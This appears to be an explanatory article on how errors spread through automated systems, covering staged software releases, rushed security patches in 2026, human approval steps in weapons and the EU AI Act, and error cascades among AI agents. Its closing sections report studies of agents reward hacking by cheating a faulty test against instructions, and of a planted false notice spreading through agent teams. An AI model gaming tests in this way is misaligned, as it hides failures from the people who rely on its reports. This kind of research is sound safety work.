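March 2020 is a poor test of the magnet effect, though it is often cited as evidence against it. On 16 March the halt came within a second or so of the opening, and on two other days within about five minutes, so most of the fall had happened overnight. The index approached the limit over several hours of trading only on 18 March. The 12 per cent fall at the close on 16 March is also weak evidence, because the 13 per cent limit no longer applied in the last 35 minutes.

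This effect is hard to study because markets get close to a limit on days when people have good reasons to sell quickly, and nobody can rerun the day without the limit. The effect is probably real but depends on how the limits are designed. A 15-minute halt costs a seller much less than being locked out overnight, and a gap of six percentage points between the first two limits gives less reason to rush than a gap of two.

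### Releasing software in stages

A software update can spread an error to millions of computers faster than any trader can sell. To limit its reach, engineers use a *staged release*:

1. They install the update on a small first group of machines.
2. An automatic health check compares these machines with the others, for example by counting crashes.
3. If the first group does worse, the system restores the previous version, which is called *rollback*. If not, the update goes to a larger group, and the check repeats.

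CrowdStrike, an American security company, skipped these steps for some of its updates. Its software runs so deep inside Windows that when it crashes, the whole computer goes down. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent its customers a small file that described new signs of an attack. According to the company's root cause analysis, the file called for 21 input values, but the program on the computers supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program had never tried to read it. The new file required the program to check that value, which made it read past the end of the list and crash.

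CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to delete the file from each one by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind. It sent files of attack descriptions to everyone at once because customers want immediate protection from new attacks. An automatic validator had approved the faulty file, but it was also built to expect 21 values. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 per cent of the computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the rest would have received protection an hour late. The company has since introduced staged releases for these files too.

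The first group has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If a fault affects a share *p* of machines, the chance that a random group of *n* shows no sign of it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects one machine in 1,000, there is a 5 per cent chance that it will not appear in a group of 3,000. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed nearly every Windows computer that loaded it, so a group of ten would have been more than enough to reveal the problem.

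A fault that appears only under special conditions can get past a group of any size. Knight also released its code in stages, but the scheme that used the flag did not start until 1 August, so the fault probably had no visible effect before then. Microsoft's July update spread over several weeks without visible trouble and contributed to an outage only in November, under heavy load. Engineers need to reproduce such conditions in a test, because they learn very little by watching a quiet system for longer.

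Rollback can fail too. CrowdStrike could not roll back its update remotely on computers that would not start. When Knight returned to its old code, the fault spread because the flagged orders kept coming. Knight also needed to stop those orders to undo the change.

### The rushed patches of November 2026

Staged releases take time, and security teams had less of it in 2026 because AI tools had begun to find security flaws much faster than staff could test the patches (the updates that fix them). Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to a count in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that Bank of America had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors patching flaws that one of Anthropic's AI models had exposed.

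Volume alone makes accidents more common. Suppose that one fix in 1,000 breaks something important. A company that makes 60 fixes a month can expect one of these accidents about every 17 months. At 1,200 fixes a month, it can expect more than one a month, even if its staff are as careful as before. In practice they will probably be less careful, since they have less time for each fix.

On Monday 16 November, customers of JPMorgan Chase and several other American banks had trouble with their accounts and payments. On Tuesday, NSANet, a classified internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA), went down. Several people have linked these outages to hurried patches:

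- Bank executives and the NSA told members of Congress so in private, according to three unnamed people whom The Washington Sun interviewed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relays the report and notes that The Next Web had not verified it.
- A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, linked badly installed patches to both the NSA outage and the banking outages, according to Forlini.
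- Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, publicly blamed recent glitches on real-time patching, as Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, reports.

The official statements were vaguer. *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks* (Veiga, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase described an isolated software bug and said other banks' payments had slowed only when Chase was a party to them. This account doesn't fit well with Moynihan's admission, or with Forlini's report that Bank of America and Wells Fargo had their own outages that week. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", but *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a possible link to a series of software upgrades.

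A bad patch would be consistent with both statements, since a patch can contain a bug and installing one is maintenance. The evidence that patches caused the banks' outages is fairly strong now that a chief executive has said so publicly. For the NSA, it comes mostly from people who were not there or would not give their names. Fixing security holes too quickly is also one of the more flattering explanations an organisation can give for an outage. Nobody has publicly identified the patches or explained what they broke.

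Government officials found no sign of an attack or a common cause. Associated Press' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blames patching and upgrading in general, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio calls the causes distinct. Patches don't explain every failure that week, since the air traffic ground stop began with the installation of a router. Experts in eNCA's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026) also blame ageing systems and cuts in maintenance staff. Inquiries continue. The Straits Times reports that the federal banking regulator has questioned lenders, and Warner wants a fuller explanation.

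### Slow release or exposure to attack

Waiting to install a patch is dangerous because attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out how to break into machines that still run the old version. AI has made this quicker. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, whom Forlini quotes, compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is a nuisance but better than a collapse.

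However, attackers are known to have exploited only 1,363, or 1.4 per cent, of the roughly 100,000 flaws that researchers and companies disclosed in 2026. An organisation that rushes every patch therefore risks an outage mostly for flaws that nobody will exploit. But it can't be sure beforehand which flaws attackers will exploit, and the count includes only attacks that somebody noticed.

A company might install a security patch on 1 per cent of its computers at once, on another 9 per cent after a day and on the rest after three days. An obvious fault in the patch would affect only 1 per cent of them, but the computers would stay unprotected for 2.8 days on average. That may be too long if attackers are already using the flaw against servers on the open internet, but the delay adds very little risk if an intruder could reach the flaw only from inside the building.

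The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took this approach in June 2026, when it ordered federal agencies to set patching deadlines by risk. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four factors: whether the public can reach the system, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the whole attack, and how much control they would gain. Agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and must also check whether someone has already broken in. They can leave low-risk flaws for longer, in some cases until the system's next major upgrade.

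Three days is too short to test a patch against everything in a large organisation, but it is long enough to install the patch on a small group first and run a health check. The order applies only to federal agencies, which must meet the deadlines in every case from about 7 December 2026. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs, a security firm, doubts anyone will make sure agencies really assess the risks, because CISA has lost much of its budget and staff.

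## Human approval steps and the laws that require them

A staged release limits how many computers a bad patch reaches, but some of them still get it. Many organisations want a person to look at an action before it happens at all, whether it is a patch that an AI model has suggested, a refused loan or a missile launch. An *approval step* is a point at which a machine must wait for a person's consent before acting. Two weaker arrangements often go by the same name, and the difference matters most when the person is busy or away:

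- **Approval before each action.** Nothing happens until the person agrees. If nobody is at the desk, good and bad requests both wait.
- **A veto during a countdown.** The machine acts unless the person objects in time. If nobody is at the desk, everything goes ahead.
- **Review afterwards.** The machine has already acted, and the person can only undo the action or make up for it.

These correspond roughly to levels 5, 6 and 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation. A veto can also fail when a reviewer is present. If five requests arrive together, each with a 60-second countdown, a reviewer who needs 30 seconds per request can judge only two before the other three go ahead unread.

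### What gets past a reviewer

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 requests a day, 1 per cent of them are bad, and the person who approves them catches 60 per cent of the bad ones. Ten bad requests arrive, the reviewer stops six, and four go through. In general,

bad actions let through = requests × share that are bad × (1 − catch rate)

| Requests a day | Share that are bad | Catch rate | Bad actions let through a day |
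|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 60% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 90% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 60% | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 60% | 40 |
| 2,000 | 1% | 40% | 12 |

The last row is included because the three numbers affect one another. One reviewer handling 1,000 requests in an eight-hour day has 29 seconds for each. The same reviewer would have 14 seconds with 2,000 requests. If the catch rate falls to 40 per cent as a result, doubling the volume triples the number of bad actions.

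The catch rate also tends to fall when bad requests are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools, in a rough imitation of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in 100 did. Even so, reducing the machine's mistakes is usually a better investment than improving the reviewer. Cutting the share of bad requests from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent leaves 0.4 bad actions a day at the original catch rate. Without that cut, the reviewer would have to catch 96 per cent of bad requests to achieve the same result.

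Reviewers also refuse good requests. If this reviewer wrongly refuses 2 per cent of them, he or she blocks about 20 good requests a day while stopping six bad ones. The approval step is then worth having only if a bad action does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, before counting the reviewer's salary.

### Patriot, 2003: seconds to object

The American Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires interceptors. In one mode an operator must confirm each shot, and in another the system fires by itself unless the operator stops it.

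On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, and the Tornado's identification equipment did not respond. Britain's board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the aircraft's path would probably have changed enough for the computer to classify it differently.

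The operators in that case did approve the shot. On 2 April, a different battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how the radar displays showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready, only to prepare them, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired almost at once. The operators could have stopped the launch only in the few seconds before it happened, and they were not expecting it.

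In a third incident, the pilot of an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that seemed to be targeting the aircraft. Nobody was hurt.

Mistakes were likely because coalition flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the war and nine ballistic missiles that Patriot batteries engaged. If the system had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. A crew that always trusted it would have been right more than two-thirds of the time, and hesitating over a real missile could have cost many lives. The Army therefore had reason to train crews to trust the system quickly, although this left them with little practice at recognising false alarms. The Board recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions,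 but this helps only if they also get better information or more time.

### Do people improve a machine's decisions?

The largest collections of experiments give an uncomfortable answer. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The same researchers published an update in October 2026, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first:

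| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 106 experiments, 370 effect sizes | 420 papers, 1,955 effect sizes |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People with AI did better than people without it, but on average the stronger of the two, person or AI, did better still working alone. The −0.35 figure is based on just 171 effect sizes because most of the newer experiments had no AI-only condition. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Even so, the agreement between two nearly separate sets of studies is fairly convincing.

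In the 2024 results, performance depended on the type of task. When people chose between fixed options, the person and the system together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19, though a gain that small could be chance. Approving or refusing a request is a choice between fixed options, so approval steps are the type of task where the combination did worse.

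It mattered more who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with the results for two tasks from one study:

| Accuracy | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

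They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. The people judging hotel reviews were barely more accurate than chance, so they had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. If this is right, approval steps will become less useful as machines outperform people at more tasks, unless the reviewer has information the machine lacks.

These averages give every mistake equal weight, but an approval step often exists to prevent a rare disaster. A reviewer who makes a system slightly less accurate overall could still be worth having if they catch the most harmful mistakes. The experiments can't show whether that is the case, because few of them involved anything like a disaster.

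Some ways of combining people and machines also don't give a person the final decision on the machine's answer. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Pooling diagnoses from doctors and AI models was more accurate than using either group alone, because they made different kinds of errors. In the 2026 update, dividing a task into separate parts for the person and the AI was also associated with better results, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison does not establish a cause.

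### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The text is in European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers must design such a system so that the people who oversee it can, as far as is appropriate:

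- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state

Most of Article 14 describes a power to intervene, and it does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But this two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and police and border forces are probably the main users of these systems.

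Under *Article 26* of the EU AI Act (European Commission), an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that the Act has separate requirements for risk management, data, record keeping, accuracy and robustness, and that human oversight is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after those are met.

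None of this is in force yet for high-risk systems. The rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives new start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. A system already on the market when the rules start is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

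Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that human overseers must catch. An inspector can easily check that a stop button exists, but would need an experiment to find out whether overseers notice errors. The requirement to "remain aware" of automation bias looks particularly weak, because in Skitka's experiment explaining the bias to people did not reduce how often they missed events.

### False security and misplaced blame

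Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight the policies require. Second, as a result, the policies make it look acceptable for governments to use faulty or controversial algorithms, because a person is supposedly there to catch the errors. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would get to review the justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the system.

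Defenders of oversight rules can say that four serious mistakes a day are better than ten, which is true if the agency would run the system anyway. Green argues that it might not. If the agency would have rejected a system that makes ten serious mistakes a day but accepts it because a reviewer will be present, the reviewer has in effect added four mistakes a day.

A better reply to Green is that institutional review happens before anyone knows which individual cases will go wrong. Someone wrongly refused a benefit next year will need a person with the power to change the decision, however carefully the agency chose its software. The two kinds of oversight can be used together, and the AI Act's other requirements already resemble part of what Green wants. Of his proposals, the requirement for evidence is the one most clearly missing from Article 14.

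Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns that the person overseeing an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, which protects the technology's reputation, rather than the driver, at the expense of the nearest operator. Elish finds the pattern in news coverage of Three Mile Island and in Air France 447. American aviation rules make the pilot "directly responsible" for the aircraft, even though computers now do much of the flying. Within days of the Uber crash in Tempe, the local police chief suggested that the company was probably not at fault but that the backup driver might face charges, and the driver was later the only one prosecuted.

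Elish gives the Therac-25 accidents as a counterexample to this pattern, because press reports blamed the computer. The accidents became public only after long inquiries, and the operators had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned.

Operators sometimes deserve blame. The driver in Tempe was looking at a phone, and if nobody could be punished for that, more drivers would probably do it. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines can't be. At both Three Mile Island and Tempe, official investigators spread responsibility more widely than the early headlines did, but prosecutors and employers don't have to follow their findings. An approval step makes it easier to blame one person, because the system records who approved each of the four bad actions but may not record that the reviewer had 29 seconds for each.

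### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The Pentagon has investigated the Iran school strike but had not published its findings by late October. Members of Congress had demanded them in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Public information about the cause therefore comes from the press. Bloomberg reported that the US military had relied on outdated information and satellite images and on Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, as Калинин (2026) relates in *Провал разведки и технологий*. According to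 Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site as a target. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired American general, has said he believes that a human made the final decision.

If Petraeus is right, the strike had an approval step and it didn't help. Someone who checks a target against the same old images that the machine used will probably reach the same conclusion, much as the backup system at NATS did with the same flight plan. The number of targets may also have mattered. Newsweek reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One person approving them in turn would have had less than 90 seconds for each. Many people must have shared the work, but nobody has published how they divided it.

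Governments have endorsed human control in general terms. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Even if it were written down, the agreement would still allow a person to approve a target every few seconds.

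### What makes a check real

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Someone who has already written "refuse" has to notice the disagreement when the machine recommends approval. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and two other ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. Together, the three methods reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation, but people liked the most effective designs least. Judging every case from scratch also takes longer, which removes much of the reason for having the machine, so an organisation could do it only for a random sample and the most serious cases. The reviewer also needs evidence that the machine did not use, such as a recent photograph or a telephone call to the applicant.

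Planted test errors, like the fake weapons in airport X-rays, show whether reviewers are paying attention, and they would also work for the 1,000 daily requests. Without them, the organisation learns about the six bad requests that the reviewer stopped but may never hear of the other four, so it can't calculate the catch rate. If it plants 20 bad requests a day, it will have 200 results after ten working days, enough to estimate a 60 per cent catch rate to within about 7 percentage points. The tests also raise the share of bad requests from 1 per cent to about 3, which should make reviewers more alert. The system must block every planted request, even if the reviewer approves it. The measured catch rate applies only to the kinds of error that the organisation plants.

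A measured catch rate also lets managers set a sensible limit on volume. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors at 300 requests a day and 60 per cent at 1,000, the faster pace doubles the share they miss. Without a limit, reviewers usually have to work as fast as requests arrive. Ben Green points out that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. Requests above the limit have to wait, as they would if no reviewer were available. If they go through automatically, the approval step has become a veto, because requests proceed unless a reviewer stops them.

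Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. Jędrzej Niklas, writing for AlgorithmWatch in 2019, attributed this partly to lack of time and fear of repercussions from superiors. A low refusal rate could instead mean that the machine is right 99 per cent of the time. Checking whether reviewers reject deliberately planted errors would show whether they are afraid to refuse or rarely have reason to. Making refusal as easy as approval also helps, because a tired reviewer will approve if that takes one click and refusing requires a written explanation and a call to a manager.

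The simplest improvement is to ask for approval less often. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 requests would do something irreversible, such as deleting the last copy of a file. A reviewer who sees only those has almost ten minutes for each. If 1 per cent of them are bad and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of the bad ones, one irreversible mistake gets through about every 20 working days. At the original catch rate of 60 per cent, one would get through about every five. The other 950 requests go ahead without approval and somebody reviews them afterwards, so nine or ten bad actions a day happen and have to be reversed.

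Reviewing reversible actions afterward, instead of approving them beforehand, makes sense only if actions are sorted correctly, and an action can often be reversed only for a limited time. A bank can recall a mistaken payment until the recipient withdraws the money. A review the next morning may be too late, so the payment needs either approval beforehand or a delay long enough for someone to check it.

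## Error cascades among AI agents

An AI agent is a language model (a program that generates text) that runs in a loop and can use tools. It picks an action, such as editing a file or running a command, receives the result, and picks the next one. One task can take hundreds of actions, far too many for a person to approve each one carefully.

The model's input at each step, called its *context*, includes most of what it has written and received so far, so an agent's error becomes part of its own later input. Unlike the pool controller, which got its wrong reading from a broken probe, an agent can produce wrong input itself. Suppose an agent tidying a company's files misreads a date at step 3 and writes down that a folder is obsolete. At step 40 the note is still in the context, where it looks no different from the correct notes, and the agent deletes the folder.

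### How errors add up over a long task

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a single failed step ruins the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is

pⁿ

An agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right completes a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time. A check that catches and repairs 90 per cent of the errors cuts the failure rate from one step in 100 to one in 1,000, which raises the completion rate to about 90 per cent. Even with the check, the agent completes a 500-step task only 61 per cent of the time.

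The check also has to avoid introducing errors into correct work. If it introduces an error into one correct step in 200, the completion rate for 100 steps falls from 90 per cent to 55.

Real steps differ in difficulty, and agents often recover from a failed command by trying something else. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore measured tasks by the time a person needs for them. The data came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and covered 170 tasks, mostly in software. Ord found that a very simple model fitted them fairly well: an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. If *h* is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length *t* is

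2^(−t/h)

The model predicts that doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks should succeed on 64 per cent of two-hour tasks. It also predicts that the task length for 80 per cent success is about a third of the length for 50 per cent success, and that the length for 99 per cent success is about a seventieth of it.

The first of these predictions was somewhat optimistic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data Ord used, succeeded 50 per cent of the time on 59-minute tasks and 80 per cent of the time on 15-minute tasks, which are about a quarter as long. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the task length for 80 per cent success is four to six times shorter than the length for 50 per cent.

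In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant failure rate after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

success rate = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the scale. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. If a person and an agent each had a 50 per cent chance of success at the same task length, the person would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

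Estimates of when an agent can work unattended depend heavily on the choice of curve. If an agent succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, a constant failure rate implies 99 per cent success on tasks of about 52 seconds. With *k* at 0.6, that length falls to about 3 seconds. Another curve that fits slightly better gives a length about 20 times Hamilton's. Ord concludes that the task lengths at which agents succeed 99 per cent of the time are deeply uncertain, which is a serious gap because much useful work needs at least that reliability.

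The fall in the failure rate may come only from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a 50 per cent chance of failure in every hour of work and the other half have a 10 per cent chance. In the first hour, 30 per cent of attempts fail. Most of the surviving attempts are on the easier tasks, so only 24 per cent of them fail in the second hour, although the risk in each task is unchanged. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of this kind can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. To find out whether it does, researchers have to examine what happens during the task.

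### Do models get worse after their own mistakes?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Akshit Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested how errors in earlier turns affect a language model's later accuracy. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn they named some of the words, and the model had to add the corresponding numbers to a running total. They then altered the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was on later turns. Larger models were also affected.

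Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. That is encouraging, since most agents now use such models, but the test covered only models from 2025 doing simple sums. An agent that has spent hours building on a wrong assumption about a program may find it harder to start over.

Zhao found that reasoning models can also get worse in long tasks because they make more mistakes on the early steps when more steps follow. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of calculations in which each answer fed into the next. Zhao gave it 100 such problems, each in a 24-step and a 48-step version, and ran each version eight times. The first 24 steps were the same in both versions, but the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version and 573 of 800 at the long one.

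The model's own earlier mistakes cannot fully explain the difference. In a repeat of the experiment, Zhao looked only at attempts that were still correct after step 18. Steps 19 to 24 went wrong in 1.8 per cent of these when the task ended at step 24, and in 13.4 per cent when it continued to step 48. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to cause most of the increase in errors. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger effect in the same direction.

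When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate fell back to roughly that of a short task. Operators can do the same by splitting a long job into parts and starting each in a clean context from a result that someone has checked. The evidence comes from two small models doing arithmetic, so it is unknown how much this would help a large coding agent. The method also depends entirely on the check, because a wrong value at the start of a new part looks just like a right one.

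### What happens in a group

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, with one writing a plan, another writing code and a third reviewing the code. The team might catch more errors than a single agent, or it might spread them. The results of three studies from 2026 seem to conflict.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for running teams of three or four agents. In each, they gave one agent instructions containing a single false statement, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. Every agent ended up relying on the notice in five of the frameworks, and 89 per cent did in the sixth. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

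How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks where a central agent hands out work, an error planted in that agent reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached only 10 to 16 per cent of agents. The central agent usually did not pass the worker's error on.

Xie and colleagues borrow a rule from the study of epidemics to predict when an error will grow:

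β × ρ > δ

β is the chance that an agent adopts an error from a message it reads, δ is the rate at which agents drop the error again, and ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. When five agents all read one another's messages, ρ is 4. In a test with a harmless code word, β was about 0.37 and δ about 0.025 for such a group, so the left side was far larger and the word spread to nearly everyone.

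The rule fails for the simplest arrangement, a one-way chain. There ρ is zero, so the rule predicts no growth, yet the code word still reached 92 per cent of agents. An error can spread along a chain without multiplying if each agent passes it to the next.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors decreased along a chain of agents. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, and scored 1,250 answers for unsupported claims. In chains of three, the average error score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, while factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769. Between one agent and the next, 35 per cent of tracked claims were corrected, 7 per cent got worse and 11 per cent disappeared. Dropping claims lowers the error score but can also remove true ones.

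Part of this improvement comes from the order of the models. Each model's average exactly matches the average for one position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA-3-70B always went third. LLaMA might have made fewer unsupported claims in any position. In a separate comparison of different orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when that model went first. So passing the answer along seems to help, but by less than the reported improvement.

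Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared errors given to one agent in a team with errors given to every agent. They ran teams of Qwen models in six arrangements, mainly on questions that require facts from several documents. The teams' accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when a factual error went to a single agent, and by 16 to 27 points when the same error was in the input that all the agents shared.

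These results may differ because only some of the agents could check the error against information of their own. A language model has learned a lot about photosynthesis in training, so it can correct another agent's mistake about it. In the study by Yu and colleagues, agents also had inputs without the error. But the agents that Xie and colleagues tested could not use general knowledge to check where a particular company keeps its data. This explanation rests on comparing experiments that used different models and scoring, so it needs a direct test.

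Yu and colleagues also tried to predict which teams would be vulnerable. They ran each task with and without an inserted error, and another AI model scored how much each agent's input and output changed. Their method, REPA, estimates each agent's response separately and then combines the estimates along the paths between agents. The correlation between the predicted and observed rankings of conditions was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that went directly from the first error to the final answer.

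REPA is much better at ranking than at predicting the size of the change. Its average error on size was 0.22 to 0.24, only slightly lower than the direct method's 0.25 to 0.26. Its ranking is still useful for deciding where to put a check. When the researchers disabled some agents' functions and then used REPA to choose one agent to repair, accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.31, close to the 0.32 of an undamaged team.

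### Cheating that spreads

Agents can copy methods from each other as well as facts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, so agents could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents running on six leading models.

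In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions that accurately described the automatic check, saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated despite the rule.

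When the shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled "rejected". Although the label marked the method as wrong, agents could still see from the code how to carry it out.

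Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating doesn't always carry over to a new problem.

Behavior varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the detailed experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the exact percentages probably won't carry over to other work.

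Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut this number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the record included an accepted cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Handing the work to a fresh agent also reduced cheating. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39 per cent cheated, close to the 32 per cent among agents with no such history.

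### Two agents with too much access

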